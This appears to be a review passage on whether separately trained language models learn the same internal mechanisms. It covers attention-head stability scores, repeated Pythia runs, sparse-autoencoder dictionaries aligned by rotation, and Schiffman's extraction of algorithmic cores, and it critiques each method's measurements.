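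The original evidence against strong universality holds up well despite the dispute, because researchers can read the representations from the weights without knowing how the network combines them. The evidence for weak universality is less secure because it depends on all runs sharing an algorithm. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined share the same single-neuron properties, but only 55 of the 100 trained on five objects appear to fit the complete circuit. The other 45 may use a variant of it or something else.

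Applying one explanation to the weights of both runs is a stricter test than comparing labels. A high guarantee for both is good evidence that they share the mechanism at that level of detail. If only one gets a high guarantee, the runs may differ, or the bound may be too loose for the other run.

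## Attention heads and internal directions in retrained language models

Researchers have no complete list of possible components for language models, as they do for groups, so they compare retrained models by whatever they can measure in every copy. Some compare where attention heads attend, and others compare directions in the residual stream.

### Matching heads across 1,210 models

For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 1,210 models across 26 transformer designs. Twenty-four designs combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and with one of two optimizers. The other two are the size of GPT-2 Small and differ only in the optimizer. The team trained 50 copies of each smaller design on 2 billion tokens and five copies of each GPT-2 Small design on 9 billion. Induction heads may not have fully formed in the smaller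 models, since Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

To score a head, the researchers take one copy as the anchor and compare the head's attention table with those of all heads in the same layer of another copy. They use cosine similarity, which treats each table as one long vector and equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They average the similarity over 100 prompts, keep the best match, and then average over all the other copies:

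S(i) = mean over copies n of maxⱼ [ mean over prompts p of cos(Aᵢ(p), Aⱼ(p)) ]

Here Aᵢ(p) is the attention table of the anchor's head i on prompt p, and j runs over the heads in the same layer of copy n.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose in the last layers. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was 40 to 80 per cent of the way through the network. Deeper designs also had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers. When Bali and colleagues allowed heads to match across layers, most still matched a head at a similar depth, but those in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

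### What the matching score measures

Attention weights are never negative, so two heads with nothing in common still get a positive score. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see, and another always puts all of its attention on a single token. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

whichever tokens the second head picks. That is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability drops sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens. At least some of the drop probably comes from the falling baseline.

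Taking the best match also gives higher scores to layers with more heads. If the similarities between unrelated heads were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, the best of 8 would average 0.73 and the best of 16 would average 0.76. The researchers acknowledge this effect when they explain why matching across all layers gives slightly higher scores. It may also be part of the reason they found a slightly wider gap between the most and least stable layers with 8 heads than with 16.

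Several heads in the anchor can match the same head in the other copy. An anchor layer with eight previous-token heads would score perfectly against a layer with one previous-token head and seven heads of other kinds. Heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours within the same model more than heads in the middle layers do, so part of the dip could be due to middle layers having fewer near-duplicates to match. Pairing each head with exactly one head in the other copy would reduce this problem.

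Heads with a high score may still have different functions, because the attention table leaves out what a head copies. A shared function is also possible where scores are low. All five retrained GPT-2 models that He and colleagues studied had a head in layer 8 that helped carry the indirect-object answer, even though layer 8 is in the range where the least stable layers tend to be.

### Weight decay and the importance of unstable heads

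Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 designs with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. In the two-layer designs, the correlation could only be 1 or −1, because a line fits any two points perfectly.

This led Bali and colleagues to test weight decay. They trained each design with Adam, a standard optimizer, and with AdamW, a version that adds weight decay. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer designs with MLPs and in all designs without MLPs, but did little for shallow designs with MLPs. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, barely changed.

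The experiment is good evidence that weight decay raises the similarity score, but heads can become more similar on this measure without becoming more alike in which tokens they score as most relevant. Smaller query weights bring the relevance scores closer together, which spreads attention more evenly across tokens. Suppose two heads score the same two tokens in opposite order. If each head's relevance scores differ by 4, the cosine similarity of their attention is 0.04. If the scores differ by 1, it is 0.65, although the order is still opposite. Researchers could check for this effect by measuring whether weight decay also makes different heads in the same model more alike.

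To test whether unstable heads matter to the model, the team set each head's output in the anchor to zero and measured the rise in perplexity. They then correlated this rise with the head's stability, separately for each layer. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative in later layers, and Bali and colleagues conclude that the less stable heads are relatively more important there. The result is tentative because, with only eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in magnitude to be significant at the 5 per cent level. It could also depend on the training seed, since the team ablated heads in only one anchor per design.

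The residual stream was more stable than the heads in every design. The researchers measured its stability with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which calculates how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs and then compares these similarities between models. But a CKA of 0.9 and a best-match score of 0.7 are on different scales, so the size of the difference means little. The residual stream also has an advantage because it starts from the identity of the current token, which is the same in every copy. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs as well would be a fairer test.

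### Repeated Pythia runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released the retrained Pythia models that Trott used for his study of previous-token heads. The release has 45 new runs, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, in addition to the original run at each size. The seed changes the initial weights and also how the software packs documents into training sequences, so no two copies see exactly the same sequences.

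Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, but the individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with the original run using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If answers are spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option on about 62 per cent of questions. The early peak may reflect simpler strategies. The researchers cite evidence that language models initially rely on how common each word is, and two copies that both do this would often choose the same answer.

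They also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the residual stream. The classifiers' performance followed a similar course in every seed, beginning to improve around step 1,000 and levelling off for most tasks around step 10,000, except in the smallest models. This shows that the copies store similar information, but not that they store it in the same directions.

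Two runs with 410 million parameters (seeds 3 and 4) had final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs whose loss suddenly jumped during training. Van der Wal and colleagues describe their rule for finding outliers as a simple heuristic, but the jumps in loss are independent evidence that something unusual happened. Someone who chose one of the ten runs of this size at random would have a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier. Trott's nine seeds at this size include both outliers, and the same curve still described how previous-token attention grew. However, most of his checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, so his data provide little evidence about instability later in training.

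### Heads that help to tell word senses apart

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used the Pythia seeds to look for heads with a more specific function, helping a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. For example, "lamb" is food in "She liked the marinated lamb" but an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". For each such pair of sentences, they measured the distance between a model's activations for the ambiguous word, then tested how well these distances predict people's ratings of how related the two meanings are.

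The distances explained 15 per cent of the variance in the ratings for the 14-million-parameter model and 52 per cent for the 410-million-parameter model. Performance jumped at around steps 1,000 and 2,000. In the smaller model, heads (3,1) and (3,2) began to attend more to the disambiguating word at about the same time. By the end of training, head (3,2) directed 76 per cent of its attention from "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly".

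In these sentences the disambiguating word always comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary previous-token head would get the same score. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted words between the two, as in "marinated kind of lamb", and used verbs instead of adjectives to indicate the meaning. The heads in the smaller model performed poorly after these changes, while several in the larger model still attended to the right word. Ablating the selected heads impaired performance, particularly in the smaller model. Head (3,2) may therefore be partly a previous-token head that is useful for this task, which would fit Trott's finding that such heads tend to form in layer 3 or 4 of the 14-million-parameter model.

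The researchers report that they reproduced their analysis of training for all seeds of the smaller model. This supports the claim that the ability and the attention pattern develop together. To show that the heads have the same causal role in every seed, researchers would need to ablate the matching head in each copy.

### When an average describes no single run

An average over seeds can be misleading if the runs fall into distinct groups. *Position* cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which random variation near the point where an ability emerges led to clusters of generalization behaviour. The paper links such clusters to different internal mechanisms. Li and colleagues found that GPT-2 learned one of two permutation algorithms, each in about half of the runs.

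The stability score could hide a split among the copies. A head with a score of 0.7 might match about equally well in every other copy, or it might score 1.0 in half of them and 0.4 in the rest. The first pattern would suggest gradual variation, and the second would suggest two kinds of model. Distinguishing these cases requires the separate comparisons, which Bali and colleagues plot for one 8-layer design.

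How runs divide between mechanisms can also change how many copies a study needs. If half of all runs learn each of two mechanisms, there is about a 6 per cent chance that five copies will all learn the same one. If only one run in ten learns the rarer mechanism, the chance of missing it is 59 per cent with five copies and about 0.5 per cent with 50.

### Why a rotation can hide a match

CKA doesn't change under rotation, so two residual streams can have a high CKA even if they use different directions for the same information. For example, model A might represent "plural" by the direction (1, 0) and "past tense" by (0, 1), while model B has the same two features rotated by 90 degrees.

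| Feature | Direction in A | Direction in B |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Past tense | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The "plural" directions in models A and B have a cosine similarity of 0, so a direct comparison fails to match them. It also wrongly matches B's "plural" direction with A's "past tense" direction, because those two are identical. Rotating B's activations back by 90 degrees fixes both errors.

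Researchers don't know the rotation between two real models beforehand, but they can estimate it by running both models on the same text. Let X and Y be tables of the two models' activations, with one row per token position and each column's average subtracted. Among all matrices that preserve lengths and angles (rotations and reflections), the orthogonal Procrustes method finds the matrix R that minimises the total squared difference between XR and Y. This is a stricter test than fitting an arbitrary matrix, because R cannot stretch any direction or combine two directions into one.

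### Sparse autoencoders have seeds of their own

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature:

f = ReLU(E · (h − b) + c)

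ĥ = D · f + b

The autoencoder learns the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. Training reduces the error between h and ĥ while penalising large values in f, so the autoencoder tends to use few features at a time. Each column of D is a feature's direction, and together the columns form a feature dictionary.

The autoencoder also starts from random weights. *Position* cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders with different random starts can learn different features. In the terms used here, the autoencoder's seed is an analysis seed, since changing it leaves the language model as it was. A comparison of dictionaries from two retrained copies may involve both kinds of seed:

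| Language model | Autoencoder seed | What a difference between dictionaries could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| The same finished model | Different | The analysis |
| Two retrained copies | The same | The models, though a shared start may make the dictionaries look more alike |
| Two retrained copies | Different | The models, the analysis or both |

As with circuits, a difference between retrained copies of a model can be attributed to retraining only if it is larger than the differences between repeated analyses of one copy. Here, repeating the analysis means training several autoencoders on each copy.

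### One rotation between Pythia seeds

In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, independent researcher Jordan McCann compared nine Pythia-70m seeds with one another and did the same for five copies of a small transformer that checks sequences of brackets. For each pair of models, he matched the features in their two dictionaries, then tested whether an autoencoder trained on one model could reconstruct the other's activations.

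The second test measures explained variance. It is 1 if the autoencoder reconstructs every activation exactly, 0 if it does only as well as always outputting the average activation, and negative if it does worse.

| Test between seeds | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a match above cosine 0.5 | at least 98% in later layers | at least 99% in middle layers |
| Average cosine of the best matches | 0.89 | 0.91–0.93 |
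| Explained variance, no rotation | negative inside the model | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance, after one rotation | 0.976–0.990 | 0.85–0.99 |

The often-quoted figure of 98 per cent is the share of features whose best match has a cosine similarity above 0.5, not the cosine similarity itself. In Pythia, the autoencoders failed in every layer from the third onward unless McCann first rotated the activations. The five bracket models in the table shared fixed input and output weights, but a second set of five that shared no weights gave almost the same results after rotation.

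The close match between dictionaries is hard to reconcile with the rotation. If one model's axes are a random rotation of the other's, its feature directions should look random relative to the other model's. In Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions, a feature's best match among 4,096 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. Values above 0.9 would make sense if the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many of their directions barely moved during training. McCann does not report whether the autoencoders had the same starting seed.

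The successful reconstruction is also weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. In the bracket model, the autoencoders explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation could therefore restore most of the reconstruction accuracy by aligning the directions in which the activations vary most, even if the individual features don't correspond.

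A more informative test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between feature strengths rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. After rotation, between 15 and 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation recovers part of the shared structure, but many features still behave differently in the two models.

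McCann also tested whether matching components matter equally in different bracket models. He aligned the components, ablated ten of them one at a time, and compared the rises in loss with those in the first model. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, although the models' outputs were nearly identical. This agrees with the preprint's prediction that tools based on activations should transfer between seeds better than those based on components.

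### How far the rotation account goes

McCann also claims that the rotation between two seeds is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random one. In Pythia-70m, the average distance between the fitted rotation and no rotation was 31.99, and the expected value for a random rotation is 32.00. Many highly structured rotations would have the same distance, so he also compared the angles by which the matrices rotate different planes, and these matched the random prediction too. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a blog post about the preprint, McCann asks readers to scrutinise this claim and his comparison of checkpoints most closely.

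McCann compared Pythia-70m seed 1 at steps 3,000 and 143,000. An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint had an explained variance of 0.91 on that checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. A rotation raised the second figure to 0.73. A head index refers to the same head throughout a run, but this result suggests that directions can drift. McCann notes that the result covers only one layer in one run.

In the preprint, McCann also tested steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Vectors from one Pythia seed changed the outputs of other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's outputs. He describes the effect as inverted, but he measured it in Pythia with KL divergence, which shows how much the output probabilities change, not in which direction. He recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another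 model, but the blog post still lists the benefit as a prediction.

### Extracting an algorithmic core

A rotation aligns the whole residual stream, most of which may be irrelevant to a given task. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for the smallest part of the activations that a task depends on and compares only that part between models.

The first step finds directions that both vary between inputs and affect the output. A direction could vary a lot without influencing the answer, or have a strong influence but hardly ever change. Let H be a table of activations with the average subtracted, and let J contain the gradients of the task's outputs with respect to those activations. Each entry of HJᵀ estimates how much one input's activation would move the output for another input. A standard decomposition,

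HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

ranks the patterns in this table by strength. Multiplying Hᵀ by the leading columns of U gives the directions that span the core.

In the second step, Schiffman tests the core by ablation. The core is sufficient if the model still does the task when only the core remains, and necessary if performance falls close to chance when the core is removed. In the third step, Schiffman fits a matrix that describes how the core's coordinates change from one step of the task to the next. The matrix's eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of axes, so they can be compared between models without rotating their axes to match.

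Schiffman first trained three small transformers from different seeds to predict random sequences made up of four symbols, where the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. Each model had a three-dimensional core. The three cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, but a linear map between them gave correlations of about 0.99, and the cores' eigenvalues matched those of the process that generated the data.

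This confirms that the method works, but it is weak evidence that the seeds converged on a particular mechanism. This task requires only the current symbol, and four points in general position span three dimensions. Almost any representation that distinguishes the four symbols would therefore give a three-dimensional core with the same eigenvalues.

### Cores for modular addition

Three two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 53 provide a harder test. Compact cores appeared at around epoch 800, when accuracy on new pairs rose. Schiffman then fitted a matrix for the effect of adding 1 to the answer. Its eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle, which indicates rotation, and each pair corresponds to one frequency. Networks trained from different seeds differed in which frequencies they used and how many, as did the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied.

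The eigenvalues do not show whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. Adding 1 fifty-three times leads back to the same answer, so any linear representation of the answers in which adding 1 is a fixed operation will have eigenvalues on this circle. This includes a simple table with a separate direction for each answer.

The cores also grew after the networks had solved the task, from about 15 dimensions to about 50 when training with weight decay continued to epoch 20,000. The number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. About the same number of dimensions was still enough for the task, but more had to be removed to disrupt it, because the networks had added redundant versions of the same computation. When Schiffman switched off weight decay soon after accuracy rose, the cores stayed compact.

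Weight decay can have this effect because it penalises the sum of squared weights. Suppose that several frequencies contribute equally to the answer and that their strengths must add up to 1. One frequency with a strength of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while four frequencies with a strength of ¼ each give a total penalty of 4 × 1/16, or ¼. Spreading the computation over more frequencies therefore reduces the penalty, provided that the weights for different frequencies interfere little with each other.

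The result complicates comparisons between seeds, because how similar two copies look may depend on when training stops. They may use different frequencies at epoch 2,000 and nearly all the same ones at epoch 20,000. The earlier observation that networks usually have a handful of frequencies may also apply only to certain training lengths and weight decay strengths.

The same theory predicts that redundancy makes networks generalise sooner. If weight decay strengthens many equivalent frequencies at once, the correct answer's lead grows faster, so the delay between memorisation and generalisation should be roughly inversely proportional to both the modulus and the strength of weight decay. Using 12 seeds per setting, Schiffman found that the delay varied with weight decay to the power of −0.95, close to the predicted −1. With moduli of 11, 13 and 17, the networks had not generalised after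 50,000 steps.

### A shared axis for grammatical number

Schiffman then applied the method to six pretrained models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. The task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The key next to the cabinets is". Each prompt's score was the sum of the logits for "are" and "were" minus the sum for "is" and "was".

In the late layers of every model, the core was a single direction. Agreement is the probability that a prompt with a plural subject gets a higher score than one with a singular subject, which would be 0.5 by chance. Keeping only this direction left agreement at 0.91 or above, removing it reduced agreement to 0.25 or below, and reversing it reduced it to 0.10 or below. In one example, reversing the direction lowered the probability of "is" after "The key next to the cabinets" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

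The effect extended beyond the four verbs that defined the score. When Schiffman altered the direction while Llama was writing freely, the model produced "artificial intelligence have". This suggests that the direction represents grammatical number more generally. A simpler method, subtracting average activations for singular prompts from those for plural prompts, would give largely the same direction.

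To compare models, he calculated where each prompt falls along each model's direction. The positions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. Some correlation is inevitable, because the position predicts which verb a model prefers, and all six models mostly prefer the right one. The correlations remained positive after he accounted for whether the subject and the distracting noun were singular or plural, so the models also agree on finer differences between prompts. But models with a common direction near the output may still identify the subject in different ways. He also used only one run of each large model, so his direct comparisons between seeds come only from the small networks.

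Indirect object identification needed two cores, one at the second mention of the repeated name and one at the last token. On new names and sentences, keeping only these cores preserved the behaviour in all six models, and reversing either one made the models rank the wrong name above the correct one. The smallest pair that was both sufficient and necessary had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, depending on the model.

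Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the core at the last token from the core at the repeated name. When he swapped the information at the repeated name, a model's own matrix predicted an average of 77 per cent of the resulting change at the last token. A matrix from another model, translated through an alignment of the two models' activations, predicted 60 per cent, while one translated through a shuffled alignment predicted none of it. Dahiya and Blondin found that several model families depend on the second mention, and Schiffman's result shows that the relation between the two positions is also similar across models. It does not show which heads carry the information between them, or whether those heads steer attention away from the repeated name or towards the other one.
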